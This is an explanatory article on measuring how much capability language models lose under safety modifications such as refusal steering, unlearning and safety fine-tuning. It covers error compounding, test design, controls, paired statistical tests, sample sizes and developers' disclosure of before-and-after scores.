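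The only direct measurement showed almost no accumulation of errors. Vitenko took 789 answers written under steering and ran the same words through the model with and without steering. Right after a steered paragraph break, the probability of the next token typically changed by a factor of several hundred. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the stored keys and values, the typical change was zero, and 99.1% of the probabilities stayed within about a fifth of their original value. But the test steered only around 1% of tokens, and because both runs used the same words, it left out any drift caused by the model writing something different. The result is good evidence that the effects of occasional steering don't accumulate in the stored context, but only weak evidence about steering every token, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

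If accumulating errors cause the damage, stopping the steering early should prevent much of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models, this often kept most of the intended change in behavior and preserved more accuracy than steering throughout. This is encouraging for developers, since refusal mostly needs steering at the start. But the result is ambiguous evidence for accumulation, because steering fewer tokens also reduces direct interference. Zhu and Zhu measured the accuracy lost to safety steering on MMLU-Pro and used MATH-500 only when steering the format of the final answer, so it's unclear how well brief steering towards refusal would preserve accuracy on step-by-step mathematics.

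### Chains of recalled facts

Compounding and shared circuitry predict different results if the steps are equally hard. Under compounding, the damage should grow smoothly with the number of steps. In the opening example, the model keeps 99% of its score on one-step problems, 90% on ten-step problems and 60% on 50-step problems, so the logarithm of the share it keeps falls linearly with length. The damage should be as large for a long chain of recalled facts as for a calculation of the same length. If refusal shares circuitry with calculation in particular, the damage should be larger for calculation than for recall at every length, including a single step.

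Researchers could test this with facts and sums that the original model gets right equally often when asked them one at a time. They would build chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps from each kind. A recall chain might go from a novel to its author, the author's birthplace, the country and its capital, with the model writing down every link. Researchers would score each link and the final answer, before and after the modification. Constant per-link accuracy along the chain would point to plain compounding, while falling accuracy would suggest that errors or steering were building up.

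No one appears to have run this test, or even to have compared a model before and after a safety modification on problems that vary in length but not difficulty. The closest available evidence comes from benchmarks whose solutions differ in length. In *Safety Tax*, s1.1-32B kept 95% of its MATH-500 score and 75% of its AIME score after training on SafeChain, and 53% and 33% after training on DirectRefusal. AIME solutions are longer, so the larger losses there are consistent with errors growing over a long computation. But AIME solutions are also harder at each step, which could explain the difference instead.

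The formula also predicts that the logarithms of the two shares should have the same ratio under both kinds of training, but the ratio is about 6 for SafeChain and 1.7 for DirectRefusal. This mismatch could be noise, since there were only 30 AIME problems. It could also arise because DirectRefusal taught the model to stop thinking.

The closest evidence for recall comes from two-step questions about facts that a model was supposed to forget. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models. They tested each fact with a direct question and with a chained one, such as which continent someone's country of citizenship is in. If success on a chain were the product of success on its links, chained questions would always lose at least as large a share of their accuracy as direct ones. This happened in only 8 of the 18 combinations of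 method and model. Gradient ascent cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 18% on direct questions and 34% on chained ones, but another method cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6% on direct questions and raised it by 16% on chained ones.

The simple product does fail here, though guessing may explain some of the failure. There are few continents, so a model that can no longer recall the country can still often name the right continent. The experiment also tested the erased facts themselves. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask about chains of facts that the developers meant to keep.

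Other results only partly fit the idea that errors compound. Wang and Bagci found that sums became more fragile with each extra number, as expected. But in the *GUARD* experiment on unlearning, gradient ascent damaged BBH far more than MATH-500. BBH problems usually need shorter solutions, so length can't explain why BBH was more fragile.

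## How should a safety modification be tested for lost capability?

Anyone who modifies a model for safety usually still has the original, so they can give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Most of the studies discussed so far compared only average scores, often on the customary benchmarks. Testing whether a modification damages reasoning more than recall requires a wider range of questions, several controls and much more data.

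### What "MMLU unchanged" leaves open

An unchanged MMLU score is decent evidence that a model has kept most of its knowledge, but weak evidence about its other abilities. The usual scoring doesn't require the model to write even one sentence. In the trace-unlearning experiment by Wang, Fan and colleagues, MMLU scores barely differed between a model that could still solve reasoning problems and one that scored zero on them.

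Guessing also hides some of the lost knowledge. If a model forgets the answers to 4% of the questions and guesses instead, it gets about a quarter of those right, so its score falls by only 3 points.

### A minimum set of tests

The set below covers seven abilities that can fail separately.

| Ability | Possible test | What a loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TriviaQA and PopQA, without source texts | Facts that are gone or out of reach |
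| Using supplied facts | SQuAD | Trouble reading the prompt or answering |
| Logic without numbers | Ordering objects from clues, working out who is lying | Faulty inference |
| Arithmetic | Newly generated sums of different lengths | Faulty calculation |
| Long mathematics | MATH-500 and several years of AIME | Trouble planning, checking or sustaining a solution |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench | Lost skill, or refusals of technical requests |
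| Tool use | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Trouble following an exact format |

Recall questions should include rare facts, which models tend to lose before common ones when their weights change. The tests should also cover programming and tool use, which Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters damaged far more than school mathematics. Some mathematics problems should involve sensitive but legitimate subjects, such as drug doses, where a safety modification is most likely to interfere.

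The model should write its answers wherever possible. The grader should accept any equivalent expression, not just an exact string match, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

Recall answers are usually short and mathematical solutions long, so comparing the two mixes up the kind of task with the length of the output. The chains of facts and sums proposed earlier would separate the effects, and a simple version needs only two lengths:

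| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | One fact | A chain of ten linked facts, all written down |
| Reasoning | One calculation | A chain of ten linked calculations, all written down |

If only the long versions suffer, the problem is length.

The questions should also be equally hard for the original model, but choosing them carelessly can make an undamaged model appear to have lost capability. Suppose the original model solves every problem in a pool 80% of the time, and the researcher keeps only the problems it solved on a first attempt. Its score on those attempts is 100%, but on a second attempt both the original and an undamaged modified model would score about 80%. The researcher should therefore use one set of answers to choose the questions, then collect new answers from both models to measure them.

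### Controls

The simplest control is to test the original model against itself, since any difference between two samples from the same model is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this for changes in a model's safety behavior. Kaplan also fine-tunes models on training sets with a known share of harmful advice, to see how small a shift the test can detect. A researcher could do the same for capability by quantizing the original model to fewer and fewer bits. If the tests can't detect the damage from harsh quantization, their failure to detect damage from a safety modification is little evidence that the modification did none.

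One of Kaplan's findings is a reason to test with the reasoning trace both on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's behavior hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the harmful share rose. A long trace might hide lost capability in the same way, by letting the model work around a weakness.

As in Lowet and Kurzeja's study, another copy of the model should receive harmless training with the same learning rate, number of steps and example length as the safety training. Testers should also measure this copy's safety, because harmless training can affect it. In that study, the control adapters made the model easier to jailbreak.

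Some unlearning defenses aim to stop a model from relearning deleted knowledge during later fine-tuning, but a model that relearns little may simply be worse at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a defense to keep the updated model close to its state before the update. Relearning stayed low, but the model learned new tasks less well than with ordinary unlearning. When they instead used a second, undefended copy given the same update as the reference, relearning fell and accuracy on new tasks was 3.5 points higher on average than with ordinary unlearning. None of the seven tests above would detect a lost ability to learn, so for a model that users will fine-tune, the evaluator should also train both versions briefly on a new task and compare their progress.

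Applying a random change of the same size as the safety modification tests whether any disturbance that large would have done the same harm. For steering, this means adding random vectors with the same length as the refusal vector, and for a weight update, a random matrix with the same rank and sum of squared entries as the real one. If the random change does no harm, that is only modest evidence that the harm is specific to the safety modification, because a random change may miss the directions the model uses most.

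The modification itself also needs repeating, because a single modified model can't show what a method typically does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training a model with 35 billion weights three times, changing only the random seed. The results varied more between these runs than they did with any change to the data or training method that the study tested.

The evaluator should count refusals, unreadable answers and answers that hit the token limit separately, and record the length of the traces. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems before the modification, with 20 unusable answers, and 700 afterward, with 140 unusable answers. Its score falls by ten percentage points, but its accuracy on the usable answers barely changes, from 81.6% to 81.4%. That would suggest a problem with finishing or formatting answers, unless the unusable ones were mostly on hard problems.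 In that case the remaining problems would be easier, and accuracy on them should have risen if the model had lost no capability.

### Comparing models at equal safety

A method can seem to do less damage to capability because it improves safety less. With refusal steering, the strength also determined whether MMLU or GSM8K scores fell more. Researchers should therefore test each method at several strengths and compare versions that are equally safe.

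In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem, in which people fine-tune a model for a task and accidentally lose some of its safety. Earlier studies of this effect chose the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the length of training almost arbitrarily, although these choices affect the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should start from a capability goal, such as accuracy on the task, and choose the settings that best achieve it, as a practitioner would, so that they measure the safety of a model somebody might use.

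SafeLoRA is a safety modification that adjusts a finished adapter to stay closer to the directions in which safety training had moved the model. Results from applying it to Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K show how much testing for lost capability matters.

| Version | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
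| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A researcher who picked the safest version would conclude that SafeLoRA costs 19 points of mathematics, while one who picked the most accurate would put the cost at under a point. The gap in safety between those two versions is about 13 answers out of 1,840, which could easily be chance. (Choosing the best of 20 versions flatters the winner somewhat, so a new set of questions should confirm the result.)

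However, it is hard to establish that two models are equally safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

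A model can appear less safe because it has lost capability. In one study, some models had learned to answer every request, including harmful ones, with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Comparisons therefore need several safety tests, a check that the answers make sense, and a test of over-refusal.

### Steady averages can hide changed answers

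Suppose a modification makes a model fail 50 questions it used to get right and pass 50 it used to fail. Its average score stays the same, but the model is worse for a user who relied on the first 50 answers.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed language models. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy typically changed by no more than 2 points, yet as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers. In Llama-2-70B, 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of wrong MMLU answers but only 5.0% of right ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the number of changed answers depends on how many questions the model was nearly undecided about.

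Compressed models with many changed answers also did worse in open-ended conversation. In worked mathematics, 12% to 30% of GSM8K answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA. Dutta and colleagues found fewer changes on easier tests in general, so difficulty may partly explain the difference.

These experiments involved compression, not safety, but any safety study could count changed answers without running more tests. Sorting the changed answers by subject would also reveal damage limited to particular subjects, such as the loss of virology knowledge after unlearning.

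### How many questions does a test need?

In *Safety Tax*, SafeChain training lowered a model's AIME score from 40% to 30%, or from 12 correct answers to 9 out of 30. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points. The drop is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

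Both versions answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison called the McNemar test. It ignores every question on which the two versions were both right or both wrong. Let *b* be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. If the modification did no harm, changes in either direction should be equally common, and

(b − c)² / (b + c)

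should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For example, if 117 of 1,300 answers get worse and 78 get better, the result is 39² / 195 = 7.8, which is clear evidence of a loss. Treating the same scores as separate samples could easily miss it. If they were 75% and 72%, the loss of 3 points would have a standard error of 1.7.

When only a few answers change, an exact calculation replaces the formula. If the SafeChain model lost three AIME problems and gained none, chance could easily explain the result, since three changes all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. The model would have to lose six and gain none, a 20-point drop, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

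The number of questions needed depends on the size of the true loss, δ, and the share of answers that change in either direction, d:

n ≈ 7.85 (d − δ²) / δ².

With this constant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the loss and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The next table applies the formula to a true loss of 3 points, using shares of changed answers within the ranges that Dutta and colleagues measured.

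| Answers that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 4%, as on TriviaQA | 340 |
| 15%, as on GSM8K with mild compression | 1,300 |
| 30%, as on GSM8K with severe compression | 2,600 |

A test of worked mathematics may need several times as many questions as a test of recall. If the modification changes 15% of answers, GSM8K's 1,319 problems are just enough to reliably detect a 3-point loss in accuracy, while MATH-500 can detect a loss of about 5 points and the 198-question version of GPQA a loss of about 8.

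### Asking each question more than once

Some of this noise comes from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and found that a model's score typically varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run. They recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the standard deviation was 6.3 points, so the average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

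Their experiments also show why both versions should be tested on the same hardware and software. Running R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 6 points, and changing the test software lowered another 7B model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. In careful repeat tests, most of the improvements that other researchers had reported from reinforcement learning on small R1-Distill models were too small to distinguish from noise, so small reported losses may also be noise.

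Sampling more answers to each question can't fully make up for having too few questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. By the paper's formula, unlimited answers would only lower that to 6.6 points, because a different set of 198 questions might have favored the other model.

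*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures both sources of noise in real benchmarks. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated attempts reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The benefit should be especially large when comparing a model with its modified version, because the two tend to get the same questions wrong.

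Temperature controls how freely a model departs from the most probable token. Miller advises against lowering it to make the model less random, because that changes the behavior under test and can make the score noisier.

Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this repetition, the standard error nearly doubled. The same correction applies when a test includes several lengths or wordings of the same problem.

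### Testing the difference between recall and reasoning

To show that a modification damaged reasoning more than recall, a researcher has to test the difference between the two losses. A clear loss in mathematics and an unclear loss in recall aren't enough, since the two losses could be equal. Suppose the original model scores 80% on both a recall test and a mathematics test, each with 1,300 free-answer questions, and the modification switches 15% of answers between right and wrong. The share of the original score that remains then has a standard error of about 1.3 points on each test, and the difference between the two shares has a standard error of 1.9 points. The researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points with the same probability would require about 4,100 questions per test.

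Running seven tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a modification did no harm and the tests were independent, at least one would still show a significant change about 30% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, includes a standard correction called Holm's method. With seven tests, Holm's method counts the strongest result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 0.7% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

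A claim that a modification did no damage also needs a margin of error. If the modification changes 15% of answers on MATH-500 but leaves the overall score the same, the 95% interval for the change in score still runs from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, and claim that the capability was preserved only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Kaplan applies this rule to changes in safety behavior.

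### Which models does the evidence cover?

Most of the experiments used open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. Larger models may be more robust. In the compression study, 4-bit quantization changed 12.8% of the correct MMLU answers in the 7B version of Llama-2, 8.7% in the 13B version and 5.0% in the 70B version. If safety modifications follow the same pattern, the published losses overstate the damage to the largest models, but only testing those models would confirm it. Model families also differ. Lowet and Kurzeja found that their adapters had somewhat smaller and more variable effects in three other families than in Qwen.

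The benchmarks are a bigger problem, because frontier models already score close to the maximum on many of them. Even the small model that Lowet and Kurzeja modified started with a nearly perfect score on GSM8K. Tests for frontier models need problems that the unmodified model solves perhaps 50% to 80% of the time.

New problems are also better than old ones, since a model may have seen the old ones in training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some models had improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which suggests that the models were overfitted to the older test.

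### Official guidance and disclosure

The most directly relevant official advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. The guidance recommends calculating how many questions a test needs, asking each one several times and avoiding benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum. It also recommends reading transcripts for formatting errors and subtle refusals, recording whether safeguards were on, and keeping results comparable across versions of a model. It doesn't set out a procedure for measuring how much capability a safety modification removes.

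Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on separate questions, which leaves fewer for the final test. The guidance suggests keeping 20% to 30% for that test. On GSM8K that is roughly 260 to 400 questions, enough to detect a loss of about 6 points but not one of 3. The guidance describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, and comparing two versions with a fixed prompt requires few questions for adjustment, so evaluators can keep more for the final test.

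In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary advice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. In separate work, NIST used results from 22 frontier models to show that more elaborate statistical models often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. A developer could apply these methods to scores from before and after a safety modification.

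Developers have a special responsibility to test for lost capability, because outsiders can rarely test a closed model as it was before its safety training. A high score for the released model doesn't show how much higher it might have been without that training. To show the loss, a developer would have to publish scores for both versions, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the rates of refusal and unreadable answers, and the test settings. Margins of error help but aren't enough on their own. Miller calls Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 a notable exception for including them, but finds that some were probably too narrow and others too wide.

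Some developers don't have a version of their model that lacks only the safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 for safety and reasoning in the same final round, so comparing the model before and after that round would mix any capability lost through safety training with any gained through reasoning training. To separate the two, the developer would need to train a second copy on the same reasoning problems without the safety examples. That could be expensive for a frontier model, but a smaller model trained the same way would at least give an estimate.
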